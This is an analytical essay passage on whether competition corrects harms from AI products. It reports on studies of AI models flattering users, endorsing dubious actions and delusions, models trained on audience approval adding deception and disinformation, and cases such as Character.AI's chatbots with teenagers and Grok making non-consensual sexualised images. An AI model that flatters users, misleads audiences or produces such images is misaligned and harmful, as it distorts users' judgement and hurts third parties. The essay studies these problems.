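Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in part of the data was zero. That part consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The study used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly dubious actions, such as forging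 a supervisor's signature.

Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. For some, the model took their side about as readily as commercial products do, and for others it disapproved.

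After the live conversation, people whose model had agreed with them felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were about twice as large. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those whose model had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose model had agreed with them.

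Even so, they preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence, so labeling AI replies would probably not protect them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require developers to test models for sycophancy before release. Their evidence supports the mechanism well. If users approve of flattery and developers train on that approval, the next model will flatter more, much as GPT-4o did. The evidence of harm is more limited. The forum had already decided who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody knows who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants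 may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured participants' intentions right after one conversation rather than their later behaviour.

### Flattery in economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a much more reassuring result. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. In one, participants received $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. Others involved investing in a fund, working out a tax bill or deciding how much dull work to take on. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

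The chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Yet talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversation narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning. Only one task, a question about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed any sign of that effect.

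Moving closer together is not always an improvement, because two people can have good reasons to save different amounts. But where a question had a right answer, people who had talked to the chatbot made smaller errors. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this is because even a flattering adviser mentions things the user had overlooked. For example, someone who wants to sign up for a lot of counting work hears that it will earn more money, which she knew, and that it gets tiring, which she may not have considered.

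They also tried a version instructed to make people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. It raised supporting arguments 77% of the time, and the benefit almost vanished. People's choices were about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. This version also made participants more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but apparently improved their accuracy less. Sycophancy did harm in this experiment too, but at ordinary levels the useful content of the advice outweighed the harm.

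Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. To encourage honest answers, the researchers granted that request for a random 1% of participants. The differences are so small that a company would lose little by adding flattery, but it would not gain either.

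Finally, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant upward trend since 2024. The lack of a trend goes against the fear that competition is driving developers to flatter users increasingly. But the results also give little support to the hope that competition will eliminate flattery, because a user who tried all 54 models would not have found one that leaned the other way.

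### How both results can hold

The two experiments covered different subjects. When Priya describes an argument with her sister, the assistant gets only her side, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A tax bill, by contrast, has the same answer whoever describes it. The difference probably has more to do with self-respect than with whether the subject is moral. Nobody's self-respect depends on how much of $3 they send to a stranger, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more damage where someone's ego or identity is involved. Their tasks did include moral choices, such as giving money away and cooperating with strangers, and the chatbot drew people together in those as well.

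The studies also used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that agreed with one that disapproved, and had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so some of the difference between their groups may be due to criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral model as the comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. But that comparison may not be fully neutral, since Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because people often took its answers as quiet approval.

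Conlon and Schwardmann's design is the right one for deciding whether to consult an AI at all. But Premise 5 is about which of several assistants people choose. Comparing a flattering model with a critical one is more relevant to that choice, because rival developers could sell either.

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred agreement to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that they did not want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. Both could be true if people like a moderate amount of validation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice.

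If this is right, competition should lead most developers to a similar, moderate level of sycophancy. This seems fairly harmless for someone choosing a pension, but worse for someone deciding whether to apologise to a friend. None of these experiments followed people as they chose and paid for assistants over months, so the long-run demand for flattery is uncertain.

Averages also hide differences among users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions of sycophancy on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people there tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, or by giving the same text to Claude or Gemini to see which would criticise it. They also wrote instructions that made ChatGPT blunter. Others, often isolated or recovering from trauma, sought affirmation. A market with many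 assistants can satisfy both groups, but the people who most need disagreement may be the least likely to choose an assistant that provides it. Noshin and colleagues still advise against removing sycophancy altogether, because some of the users who sought affirmation found real comfort in it.

### Companion apps and emotional dependence

The case for premise 5 is weaker where affirmation is the product. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Replika, one of the earliest, became popular during the pandemic, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When the company began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. For such users, leaving is far harder than it would have been for Leah, who stayed with her assistant because leaving would have taken an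 afternoon's work.

Good evidence is scarcer on how often such dependence harms people. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A review of research on companion AI, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, and many claims about manipulation for profit as hypotheses that still need testing.

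Ibrahim and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they assigned people to models at random. For three weeks, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or had no AI. By the end, those with the sycophantic model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but unlike commercial companions, the models in the experiment did not remember past conversations.

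The commercial incentive may be stronger for the users at greatest risk. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that people's conversations tend to last longer when a chatbot endorses their delusions. This is a correlation, but if the endorsement does keep people talking, a developer that trains its model for long conversations could make it worse for these users without knowing they exist.

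### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI let people create and talk to chatbots that played celebrities, cartoon characters or invented companions. It marketed the service as safe for users aged 13 and over. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports her allegation that Character.AI and Google, its financial backer, knowingly tested a risky product on the public, including children. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' statements, but the judge let the case go ahead.

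Few people would defend premise 5 for children. A 14-year-old's wish to spend the evening with a chatbot is poor evidence that doing so will benefit him. Markets for children's products usually rely on parents to choose, but parents can't easily do that for an app that a child can open alone and confide in privately.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators. The young users had not asked for the change, and the headline of Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* indicates that they wanted the product back.

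Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits from families. That January, Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first state to sue a company over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

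Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The operational problems seem to have been serious even without the lawsuits. According to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment*, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August, or about $9.5 million a month. Its best month's revenue was $5.3 million, roughly $4 million less than those monthly costs.

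Character.AI still had about 12 million active users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that revenue had peaked in August, two months before the filing. One problem was that people talked to the characters for hours, and every reply cost money. Computing cost about 58 cents per user each month, while revenue in August was about 44 cents per user. That gives a developer a financial reason to shorten conversations, but it applies equally to harmless and harmful ones, and it weakens as computing gets cheaper or advertising brings in more.

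Character.ai's app is likely to outlast the company that made it. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, won the bidding with an offer worth $32 million, including the non-cash part. Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A Delaware court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

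The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but it would get adults' conversations. Users who chose a companion because they could confide in it had no say in who would own those conversations. A group of states objected to the transfer in November. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the states point out that some of the conversations reveal self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and that the contract would not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests.

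### Market, courts or publicity

Customers' choices did little to correct Character.AI. Children kept using it until the company barred them, adults still use it, and high running costs caused the bankruptcy. Protection for minors came mainly from lawsuits and officials' threats of more. Publicity also helped, by alerting other families, attorneys general and business partners to the deaths. In September 2025, Disney demanded that the company remove its characters, complaining that the chatbots were damaging Disney's reputation and endangering children. That was commercial pressure, but it came from a company protecting its brand and relied on copyright law.

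Publicity was almost enough on its own to make OpenAI act on GPT-4o's obvious faults. Users posted absurd answers online, and OpenAI responded before many of them could have switched to a rival or sued. The less obvious faults took longer. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations only after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. It had already been working on safer behaviour, partly because of its own research, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for that work.

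OpenAI withdrew its flattering update three days after finishing the release, while Character.AI did not stop open-ended chats with minors until 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Users noticed and disliked the flattery, so they could get it corrected quickly. Character.AI's users liked the product, so the correction had to come from someone else, and the courts could act only after a child had died. This delay is the main argument for laws on companion chatbots that apply before anyone is hurt.

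## Satisfied users and harm to others

With GPT-4o and Character.AI, the people most at risk were the products' own users. Premise 6 of the argument from competition is that a product harms nobody other than its users. Competition gives developers little reason to prevent harm to others, and sometimes rewards them for causing it.

Suppose Tom runs a café and uses an AI agent to arrange his deliveries. One developer's agent books vans for after 7 a.m. A rival's agent books them for 5 a.m., when drivers charge less, and saves Tom £30 a week. The vans wake ten households on his street, each of which would pay £5 a week to sleep undisturbed. The harm to the street is worth £50 a week, £20 more than Tom saves. Tom still prefers the rival's agent, and the first developer has to copy it or lose customers like him.

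The first five premises hold here. Tom knows what he is getting, could leave, pays for the agent himself and is better off with it, and the developer knew how to build it. His neighbours can't reward the quieter agent, because they don't buy delivery software. Those who buy his coffee could stop, but only if they work out why the vans come at five. More competition between developers would lead to early deliveries on more streets.

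### Losses that come through prices

AI can also cost people money without affecting them directly. Suppose Ines translates hotel brochures for £300 each and has to cut her price to £100 because her clients could use AI instead. She loses £200 on each brochure, and the client gains £200. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that comes through prices. They don't usually treat it as a market failure, because the money has only changed hands. The early vans are different because the neighbours lose more than Tom gains, and nobody receives the difference.

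This reasoning is about the total, so it leaves out fairness. Ines may need the £200 far more than a hotel chain does. That is a good reason to help her, but not necessarily a reason to keep translation software off the market.

The distinction is less sharp in real markets. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* cites a 1986 paper in which Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are generally present when information is imperfect and some markets are missing. Ines, for example, might have bought insurance against a collapse in the price of translation, but nobody sold it. Without such insurance, a fall in prices can do net harm even if buyers gain as much money as sellers lose.

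### Training models to win over an audience

Nobody in Tom's story meant to wake the neighbours. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested whether language models also pick up harmful habits without anyone intending it, when their training rewards only success with an audience.

They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two versions and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support, or which post to like.

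El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", a model learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of both versions. A more capable model then checked new pitches, statements and posts for problems.

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, as mentioned earlier. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

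The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in harm are relative, and most start from a low level. "Disinformation" means any figure that the source did not contain. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

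Each pair of figures for sales and elections also combines results from different training runs. The model that gained 6.3% in sales made 5.7% more deceptive pitches, while the model that made 14.0% more gained 5.9% in sales. The table pairs results from the same run, and all its runs used the text feedback method.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Share of texts before training | Share after |
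|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Adds figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Adds figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Adds figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result in the table is weak. Out of 1,024 pitches, the number of deceptive ones rose from about 23 to 27. When El and Zou checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the results ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, which is wider than the gap between the two averages. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, with about 17 posts before training and 49 after. But Llama became more popular on social media while adding fewer figures, so winning an audience does not always require making things up.

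El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and the trained models won again. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18%, populist language rose by 19%, and disinformation in elections did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated audiences may not respond as real people would, particularly since the first one included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou partly tested this by having 38 people compare pitches for 49 products. The participants chose the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated shoppers had. The simulation therefore seems to predict quite well which pitch people find more attractive at first sight.

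But the participants spent no money and received no products. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A real buyer who found that the case was hard plastic could return it and leave an angry review. Someone who reads a false death toll has no product to check the claim against. No human participants judged the campaign statements or the posts. The experiment is good evidence that training on an audience's approval can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it, but poor evidence of how much this happens in real markets. The effect is probably smallest where buyers soon discover that a claim is false.

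Developers can limit the problem if they choose to. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system refused the job, though it accepted their jobs for sales and social media.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the first days of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed other people on a very large scale. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. Anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. The feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

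Grok then received a surge of requests, many of them to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a picture of herself on 5 January.

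There are two main estimates of how many images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error could make the figure for children about a fifth too high or too low.

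The group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle News notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or establish who had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore have been harmless or wanted. But even the lower estimate is very large. One of the largest earlier websites for fake sexual videos of real people had 43,000 videos at its peak.

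On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Two days later, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying customers. This greatly reduced the number of images, but X continued to sell access to the feature. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the restriction raised X's in-app purchase revenue by 18% in a single day.

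Outside pressure grew over the following week. On 9 January, three US senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, the senators argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims that their stores keep users safer. The British media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. On 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying customers. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children were still online.

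Apple also privately threatened in January to remove Grok from the App Store, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, though the public learned of this only in April. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple had found that both X and Grok broke its rules, and that it rejected xAI's first attempt to fix Grok before accepting a later one.

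Regulators have responded more slowly. The European Commission announced another investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence about X but had not decided whether the company had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate the making of images in the separate Grok app because the law did not fully cover chatbots, but it says the company restricted the app after the two held talks. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

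On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the company's reply that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* reports that the US Justice Department had similarly argued in August that only the users were to blame.

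Whoever is legally to blame, the people who asked for the images got what they wanted, and X got a lot of attention. The women in the pictures were not buying anything, so they could not apply pressure by refusing to buy. Those who used X could close their accounts, but that would not have stopped anyone from altering a photograph of them.

Virginia alleges that Musk pressed his staff to loosen Grok's limits because xAI was losing to its rivals. If so, competition helped cause the harm, since a company that was behind offered something the leaders wouldn't. Virginia also alleges that xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry. If most other developers had such safeguards, these did little to protect the victims, because a single willing company could supply everyone who wanted the images.

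Apple's threat shows that private companies can sometimes protect third parties. Apple controls access to many of Grok's customers and has a reputation for safety to defend. But the threat came alongside pressure from senators, regulators and the press, so nobody can say how much of the correction was due to the market.

### When each choice is reasonable and the total is bad

The people who asked Grok for these images could easily have seen that they were hurting someone. In other cases, every user behaves reasonably and the result is still bad for everybody, including the users.

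Social media may be an example. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then asked the students about deactivating their own accounts together with those of other students at their university. On average, users would have paid $28 to get everyone off TikTok and $10 to get everyone off Instagram.

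TikTok looks like a valuable product from the first set of answers, but the second set suggests that much of its value to a student comes from not being the only one without it. An app can therefore harm people who don't use it and then attract them by relieving that harm. Students' friends are often on the same apps, so this effect may be weaker for other people.

AI agents could create similar traps. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the example of job applications. Suppose 100 graduates each send five careful applications. One uses an AI agent to send 50 and improves her chances, so the others do the same. Each graduate now has about the same chance as before, but employers have 5,000 applications to read instead of 500, and a well-written letter no longer shows that the applicant cares about the job.

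*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a trap in which employers harm one another through lost sales. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves £100,000, but the workers it dismisses spend £150,000 less, which reduces each firm's sales by £15,000. The firm therefore gains £85,000 by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves £100,000 and loses £150,000 in sales, leaving it £50,000 worse off. The trap depends on dismissed workers spending less, so it would be much weaker if they soon found other jobs at similar pay.

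*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn money to spend.

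If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose to one that doesn't. Even if every firm's AI does exactly what the firm wants, less and less money will reach ordinary people, and businesses will have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will also need its citizens less. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence the laws that might slow it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, or even extinct.

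This would fundamentally undermine the argument from competition, because markets respond to people who have money. An assistant that served its user perfectly would do little to help someone who could not afford food.

The steps in the argument are plausible, but nobody has measured most of them. Labour kept its share of income through a century of earlier automation, which is some reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking, whereas AI may replace the thinking too. They also accept that people could stay prosperous by owning shares or receiving government payments, while losing influence relative to AI systems. The political step seems the least certain, because when wages began to fall, people could vote for a share of the profits while governments still depended on them.

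### Bargaining over harm

Defenders of markets have a good reply to much of this, from the economist Ronald Coase. The usual version, as Lü (2025) states it in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, is that rational people will reach the best distribution of resources on their own if property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing.

Tom and the ten households can reach the cheaper outcome by bargaining, whichever side has the right. The right determines who pays. If the households have a right to quiet, Tom would have to pay them at least £50 a week to save £30, so he books later vans. If Tom has the right to early deliveries, the households can offer him £4 each. He gives up £30 and receives £40, while each household pays £4 for sleep worth £5. The vans come after seven in both cases. If early vans saved Tom £80 instead, they would come at five, because he could pay the households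 £60 for permission, or go ahead without paying if the right were his.

The obstacle is the cost of bargaining. The deal for quiet is worth only £20 a week to Tom and the households together. If arranging and policing it takes more than £20 worth of everyone's time, they won't make the deal, and Tom's vans will keep coming at five if he has the right to send them then.

AI agents could remove much of that cost. Shahidi and colleagues point out that it comes from tasks such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them, which agents may soon do for almost nothing. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, gives some examples. If your child has asthma, your agent could ask a high price of diesel lorries that want to use your street. A lorry's agent would pay or choose another route, and everyone's agents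 would drop their price for a neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly.

A small version of this already exists. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Cloudflare, a company that manages website traffic, lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit. This is a promising case because the site owner knows who is causing the harm and can turn away an agent that won't pay. In many other cases, the people harmed can't do one or both of these things.

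### Who holds the right

Somebody has to decide who holds the right before anyone can bargain. Krier accepts that this is a collective choice, and he would start from existing law and change it through democratic politics. He also accepts that the choice can affect the outcome as well as who pays. Suppose Tom's neighbours are poor and can spare only £2 a week each. If Tom holds the right, they can offer him only £20 to give up a £30 saving, so the vans wake them. If they hold the right, they can still refuse anything below £5 each and keep their sleep.

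Krier suggests giving poorer people free AI agents, or credits to buy them, and using equal votes instead of money for some community decisions. The agents would help poorer people negotiate, but wouldn't enable them to pay as much as a richer neighbour could.

Grok shows how much the outcome of bargaining depends on who holds the right at the start. If users had a right to make the images, a woman would have to pay every one of them not to, and people could threaten to make images just to collect the money. If she holds the right to refuse, users have to ask her first, so the right itself protects her and little bargaining is needed. Krier does not propose bargaining over such cases where they are criminal, because he treats the law as an outer limit on what any agent may do for its user.

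### Finding the victims and reaching a deal

An agent can also claim payment only for harm that somebody has noticed. A voter who believes a made-up number doesn't know he has been harmed. If a recommendation system makes a whole country angrier, nobody can say how much it has harmed each citizen.

Even when everyone knows about the harm, people may hide what they want. If Tom holds the right, each household would like the others to pay him. If five of the ten claim to sleep soundly, the other five value quiet at £25 in total, which is less than the £30 Tom saves. Faster agents don't solve this, because an agent loyal to its user would tell the same lie.

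The opposite problem arises when the households hold the right, since one of them could demand a huge sum. Krier proposes a club in which each household privately states the least it would accept, and software combines the answers into a single offer. He also suggests charging people a percentage of whatever price they name. He thinks households would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might prevent the deal without increasing anyone's payment.

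That depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose early vans save Tom £80, and the club asks him for the total of the households' stated amounts and divides it equally among them. If one household says £15 instead of £5, the total rises from £50 to £60, Tom still accepts, and each household gets £6 instead of £5. A better rule could reduce the temptation to overstate, but somebody has to design it and get people to join.

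Experiments with AI agents support this. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and a different target good, then let them barter. Pairs traded well, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly, and the agents did not invent money when allowed to issue IOUs. When Imas and Krishnan supplied money and an exchange, every agent obtained its target good. The result suggests that agents need institutions as well as intelligence, although these agents were trading ordinary goods, not settling disputes about harm. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents bargain poorly when their positions are unequal, as those of a factory and its neighbors often are.

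The social media trap may be one of the better opportunities for agents to negotiate an agreement. A student's agent could promise that she will leave TikTok if four fifths of her year do the same, and collect matching promises from everyone else's agents. The people involved are easy to identify, and it is fairly easy to check whether they have left. Agreement is harder for the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* because each does best if the others agree to keep their staff while it stays out, so free negotiation would not be enough. Automation is also expensive to reverse, which makes it hard to punish a firm that breaks its word.

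### Enforcing the deal

Suppose the households promise Tom £40 a week, and he spends £1,000 on a storeroom so that he can take fewer, later deliveries. Once he has built it, their agent offers him only £10, which economists call a hold-up. Tom can't get the £1,000 back, and he would not have built the storeroom if he had expected the lower offer.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied a similar problem in a simple contracting game. A type of renegotiable contract had encouraged investment in an experiment with people, but it failed to protect the investor when two AI agents played. A suitably priced contract that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game. Such a contract works only if both sides can bind themselves to it, which usually requires a third party to enforce it.

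Krier expects automatic payments held in escrow and records of agents' reputations to handle much of the enforcement of agreements, with courts as a backstop. He therefore still wants a state, but a smaller one. He also excludes some harms from bargaining. A person who plans to release a deadly pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment could compensate the people it killed.

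## When legislation is unnecessary

A harm that neither competition nor bargaining corrects may still not need a new statute. For a particular AI product, the answer depends on three questions:

1. Which of the six premises fails?
2. Does general law already give somebody enough reason to prevent the resulting harm?
3. If not, would a new rule prevent more harm than it costs?

New rules look better than they are if nobody asks how much harm competition and general law already prevent. Imagine an AI product that would do £100 million of harm a year if nothing restrained its developer. The fear of losing customers prevents £60 million of that and the fear of lawsuits another £25 million, leaving £15 million. A rule that halves the remaining harm prevents £7.5 million of it. If companies spend £10 million complying, the rule costs more than it saves, even though £10 million is small compared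 with £100 million. But if customers can't see the harm and victims can't sue, the same rule prevents £50 million of harm, five times what companies spend complying.

### Liability and regulation

General law works mainly through liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards. Most AI legislation is regulation, which tells companies in advance what they must do. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), argues that the choice between the two depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought it broadly made sense that courts handle ordinary accidents while regulators handle serious hazards to health and the environment.

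Developers usually know more than officials about how their products fail. Liability lets developers use that knowledge to choose their own precautions, whereas a regulator has to write one rule for many companies. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell supposes that the regulator knows only how dangerous companies are on average. The regulator's best uniform standard then makes the safer companies spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. The regulator can have the advantage if it knows something individual companies don't, perhaps because it collects accident reports from all of them.

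The model also shows why a company may refuse to take precautions that are plainly worthwhile. If it spends x on care, it causes a harm h with probability p(x). Victims sue with probability q, and the company has assets y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Society would be better off if it minimised x + p(x) × h.

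For example, suppose a developer could spend $20 million on testing that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The testing is worth $50 million to society (0.5% of $10 billion). But a developer with only $1 billion to lose reduces its expected losses by $5 million, so it doesn't test. This is true even if victims are certain to sue and the law entitles them to full compensation. The developer would need at least $4 billion at stake before the testing paid for itself.

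A richer developer may also skip the testing if suits are unlikely. With $10 billion in assets, it tests only if the chance of a suit is above 40%. Suits may be unlikely because victims don't know what harmed them, or because each lost less than a lawyer would charge. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that courts can make up for missing suits by raising damages. If injurers pay in only one case out of four, damages should be four times the harm. But that would mean $40 billion for a $10 billion disaster, and the increase would not deter a developer with only $1 billion to lose. Other remedies are to require a minimum level of assets, or to hold liable a richer party with some control over the risk, as families tried to do when they sued Google along with Character.AI.

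Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect companies that never harm anyone.

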